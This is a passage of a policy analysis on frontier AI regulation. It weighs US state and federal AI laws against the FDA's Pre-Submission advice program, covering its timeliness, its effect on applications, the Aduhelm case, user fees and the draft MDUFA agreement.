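### What current law gives developers to prepare for

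Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. This lends some support to the AI Now Institute's point about fines.

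Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to a July 2026 article by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of these duties requires a developer to get permission to release a model, so the advocates of mandatory approval are right that consultation would not lead to a decision on release. Consultation could still help a developer write a better safety framework. The Illinois audit comes closest to a release decision because an outsider will judge the company's work, and a record of official advice might be useful evidence. But the audit is annual rather than a condition of each release, and the auditor would probably not be the body that gave the advice.

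Federal bills would not change the situation much. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require outside audits, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to the accounting firm EY. Those duties do not amount to mandatory approval either. The act would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

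Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model, and Politico published the draft on October 16. Officials would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

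The draft would reverse the FDA's arrangement, in which the company has to prove its case before it can sell. Consultation could still matter in court, where a developer might cite favorable advice as evidence that its tests were sound, and the government might cite advice the developer had ignored. Developers that foresaw this might choose not to seek advice.

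## What the FDA's record shows on the disputed points

Supporters of consultation for AI assume that a public body can answer companies quickly and that its answers lead to better tests. Critics worry that a regulator that works closely with companies will start to adopt their views. The FDA answers thousands of Pre-Subs a year, and its record is good evidence that a well-funded agency can do so on time. The evidence is much weaker on whether the answers improve tests and whether working closely with companies sways the regulator.

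### Answering on time

Companies sent the FDA 4,502 Pre-Subs in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. That was 26% more than the average for the previous five years.

The agency measures its timeliness using a slightly smaller group of requests, excluding those that companies withdrew or abandoned. In the fiscal 2024 group of 4,087, it sent written feedback on time for 99%, against a goal of 80%, which would have been 90% with fewer than 4,060 requests. For fiscal 2025 the goal rose to 90%. By the end of that year, the FDA had met the deadline for 97% of the answers due, from a group of 4,198. Another 626 answers were not due yet.

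The FDA reached these figures without turning many requests away. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, none of its eight device offices rejected more than 3% of Pre-Subs at the initial check, according to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). But on-time rates varied between offices. The cardiovascular office's rate fell from 98% in fiscal 2023 to 91% for fiscal 2026 requests due by the end of June. The offices for laboratory tests and imaging devices were both at 99%. A few companies have waited far longer than 70 days, including one that waited 307 days for an answer from the neurological office.

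Most answers arrive close to the deadline. The neurological office took an average of 67 days to answer in fiscal 2025, and at least 40% of its answers took 70 days or more. The deadline seems to determine how long answers take, which suggests that an agency without one might take longer.

This punctuality depends on a large budget. The whole device review program, which includes Pre-Subs, cost $683 million in fiscal 2025, and the FDA collected $420 million in fees. Payroll averaged about $222,000 per full-time position. Because the FDA met its Pre-Sub goal for fiscal 2023, the current agreement allowed it to collect extra fees in fiscal 2025, and its hiring target rose from 24 people to 83. It hired 79 and blamed the shortfall on a federal hiring freeze.

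An emergency can still keep the FDA from giving advice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency moved resources to urgent work and closed some Pre-Subs without feedback.

The agency has had more trouble giving advice quickly and in closer contact with companies. Under its Total Product Life Cycle Advisory Program (TAP) pilot, it aims to hold a call with a device maker within 14 days of a request. It met that deadline for 96% of calls in fiscal 2025, but for only 85% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, when it held just 52 calls and its goal was 90%. An AI institute might find TAP a more useful comparison than the main Q-Submission program, because only a few companies develop frontier models and they would probably want quick answers.

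None of these figures measures the quality of the advice. An answer that arrives by day 70 counts as on time even if it resolves nothing.

### Whether the advice improves applications

The overall figures show no obvious sign that Pre-Subs lead to better applications and fewer questions from the FDA, as intended. The average 510(k) took 139 days from submission to decision in both fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, including the time companies spent answering questions, although companies sent 24% more Pre-Subs in fiscal 2024. Among 510(k)s submitted in fiscal 2025, the FDA asked for additional information on about two-thirds of those that had reached the point of that decision by September.

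These averages do not show that the advice failed. They combine companies that used a Pre-Sub with companies that did not, and the pandemic disrupted reviews for part of the period. Devices may also have become more complex.

Comparing the two groups of companies directly would be better, but the result could still be badly misleading, because companies with harder devices have more reason to ask for advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies make simple devices and 100 make novel ones. Without advice, a decision takes 100 days for a simple device and 200 for a novel one. Advice saves 20 days in every case. If 20 makers of simple devices and 80 makers of novel devices use a Pre-Sub, the average times are:

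with a Pre-Sub: (20 × 80 + 80 × 180) / 100 = 160 days

without a Pre-Sub: (80 × 100 + 20 × 200) / 100 = 120 days

The companies that got advice would appear to wait 40 days longer, even though the advice saved each of them 20 days.

The bias could also run the other way, because a company with experienced regulatory staff might be more likely both to use a Pre-Sub and to write a good application. Experience probably varies with the type of device. According to the FDA, small businesses submitted 51% of 510(k)s in fiscal 2025 but 81% of De Novo requests. A fair comparison would have to match companies as well as devices.

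Some of the benefits would not appear in review times. After discouraging feedback, a company might drop a weak product or redesign a study that would have failed. If the company never applied, an analysis of applications would not include it.

Researchers would also need to know which applicants had used a Pre-Sub. A company that did not mention its Pre-Sub in its application could be wrongly counted as not having used one. Such errors would tend to make the two groups look more alike and hide part of any real effect.

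Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that reviewed the wider program, found that the FDA had met almost all its obligations under the 2017 agreement, according to Citeline's *MDUFA IV Report*. The main exception was overdue guidance on digital health. Meeting these obligations does not necessarily mean that applications improved.

In December 2024 the FDA awarded a contract for another independent assessment, which includes an audit of Pre-Subs. The contractor could not begin that audit before October 2025 and was to publish its findings within a year. An audit can check whether staff answered the questions companies asked and whether the advice was consistent. To measure the effect of Pre-Subs on applications, the auditors would also have to follow the same devices through review.

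The FDA already plans to collect some of this information for TAP. Under *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, a draft of the next agreement, the FDA would track how long TAP devices spent in review and how often reviewers asked for more information. For Pre-Subs, it would report the number of requests, response times, meetings and whether minutes were on time, but nothing about the later applications. An AI institute could avoid this gap by recording from the start which advice a developer followed and the results of later testing.

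### Close contact and independent judgment

Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, is the best-known recent case in which critics thought the FDA had worked too closely with a company. The FDA reviewed it outside the Q-Submission program because it was a drug. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an early analysis suggested they would fail. A later analysis of more data suggested a benefit in one of them, and FDA staff worked with the company to interpret the results.

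In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the staff of two House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year starting July 2019. They called the collaboration atypical and found that the agency did not properly document all of these contacts. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for a panel of outside experts. None of the 11 experts who voted accepted the positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, through a faster route that relied on the drug's effect on amyloid plaques in the brain.

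The FDA replied that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and that frequent contact with companies was part of its job. Its own review had found that the contacts with Biogen before the company's application were appropriate. The agency also said it had begun making changes in line with the committees' recommendations.

The investigation gives good reason to distrust undocumented contact and joint documents. It does not prove that close contact caused the approval, since FDA staff may have found the data persuasive. One notorious case also cannot show how often close contact distorts decisions.

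The case also differed from a Pre-Sub because FDA staff and Biogen discussed the results of finished trials, while Pre-Subs generally concern plans. Aduhelm is therefore a stronger warning about government testers who help a developer interpret its results than about advisers who comment on a test plan. Advisers could still become attached to a plan they had helped to improve. Written feedback and agreed minutes, as in a Pre-Sub, would at least let an outsider check what the advisers had said.

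User fees raise a broader concern about the FDA's independence. In its main device review office, fees paid for 81% of the staff time devoted to the program in fiscal 2025, up from 73% a year earlier. The FDA keeps a company's fee even if it rejects the device, and the agency's performance goals reward speed rather than approval. But the industry helps set the deadlines, and reviewers in a hurry may look less closely.

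In testimony to Congress about the similar fee program for drugs, Cavazzoni and Marks (2022), who led the FDA's drug and biologics centers, said fees had helped bring patients safe and effective products sooner without compromising the agency's standards. Both were defending a program that funded their own centers.

Rejection rates cannot settle the argument. Among 510(k)s submitted in fiscal 2025 and decided by September 2025, the FDA found 45 of 1,914 devices, or about 2%, not substantially equivalent to their predicates. The rate may be low because reviewers were lenient, because companies had learned what the agency wanted, or because they withdrew weak applications before the agency could reject them.

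The negotiations over fees give the industry more direct influence. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the FDA negotiated the draft agreement with two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, according to its notice in the Federal Register. It held separate monthly consultations with patient and consumer groups, health professionals and academic experts, so patient groups could comment on the agreement but did not negotiate it. The FDA published minutes of the meetings.

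In a public comment, the National Center for Health Research (NCHR) criticized the draft's omissions and asked the industry to help give the FDA timely access to registries, which record how devices perform in patients after they go on sale. It did not want that access to depend on medical societies or other groups that take money from device companies. Under the draft, fee money for "real-world evidence" (data from ordinary medical care) would go only to work that supports applications. If patient representatives had taken part in the negotiations, they might have pushed for more spending on safety after approval.

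AdvaMed defended the draft on other grounds. According to MichBio's *Stakeholders Generally Back Draft MDUFA VI Letter Despite Concerns*, its executive vice president, Zach Rothstein, said at a public meeting in August 2026 that the agreement built on successful programs and made practical improvements. AdvaMed argued that patients' access to devices depends on a predictable and adequately funded review program. That is a good argument for funding the FDA properly, but it does not justify letting only the industry negotiate the terms.

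### What the draft agreement would fix

The FDA published the draft agreement in July 2026 and took public comments. The law requires the agency to consider those comments, revise the draft if necessary and present its recommendations to Congress. The FDA's authority to collect device fees expires on September 30, 2027, so Congress would have to pass a new law for the program to continue.

Several of the proposed changes point to weaknesses in the Pre-Sub program. For example, a small follow-up question currently has the same 70-day deadline as an entirely new request. By the end of 2027, the FDA would introduce a shorter route for questions about a Pre-Sub closed within the previous 180 days. A company could raise one substantial topic in about ten pages and would receive a written answer without a meeting. The FDA "intends" to answer within 45 days, but its formal performance goal for these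 requests would remain 70 days.

Under the draft, companies may ask questions that one reviewer could typically answer within 30 minutes by email or through an online portal, instead of filing a Pre-Sub. This option excludes complex or novel issues, so many questions about a new AI system would probably not qualify.

The FDA also wants companies to use the program more selectively. A company would get the proposed $2,000 fee back as a credit toward the fee for a later marketing submission. Even if companies had paid it for all 4,502 Pre-Subs in fiscal 2025, the fees would have covered only about 1.3% of the device review program's costs, so the main purpose is evidently to discourage unnecessary requests. According to the Federal Register notice, the fee should "promote efficient use of the program." The credit might also encourage companies to tell the FDA which Pre-Sub led to each application,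 and this would help researchers compare them.

Another change would give a company 60 days to ask for a supervisor's review if it thought new Pre-Sub feedback contradicted earlier feedback. The industry apparently considered inconsistent advice enough of a problem to seek a remedy, although the draft has no information on how often it happens. The provision covers contradictions between two Pre-Subs but does not mention reviewers who depart from Pre-Sub advice when they later judge an application.

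Companies have also caused some of the delays. They submitted their draft minutes on time after only 73% of fiscal 2025 meetings with the cardiovascular office. The draft agreement would require companies to promise at the beginning and end of each meeting to submit the minutes on time.

The FDA has not solved the problem of rising demand. The draft drops the current agreement's annual hiring targets. Instead, the device center would disclose each office's headcount twice a year and the number of people hired once a year, as MedTech Dive reported. The 90% goal would apply to no more than 5,000 Pre-Subs a year, about 11% above the number companies sent in fiscal 2025. Beyond that limit, the FDA would still try to give timely feedback on certain priority devices. It would answer other companies only as resources allowed and only if doing so would not delay its decisions on applications.
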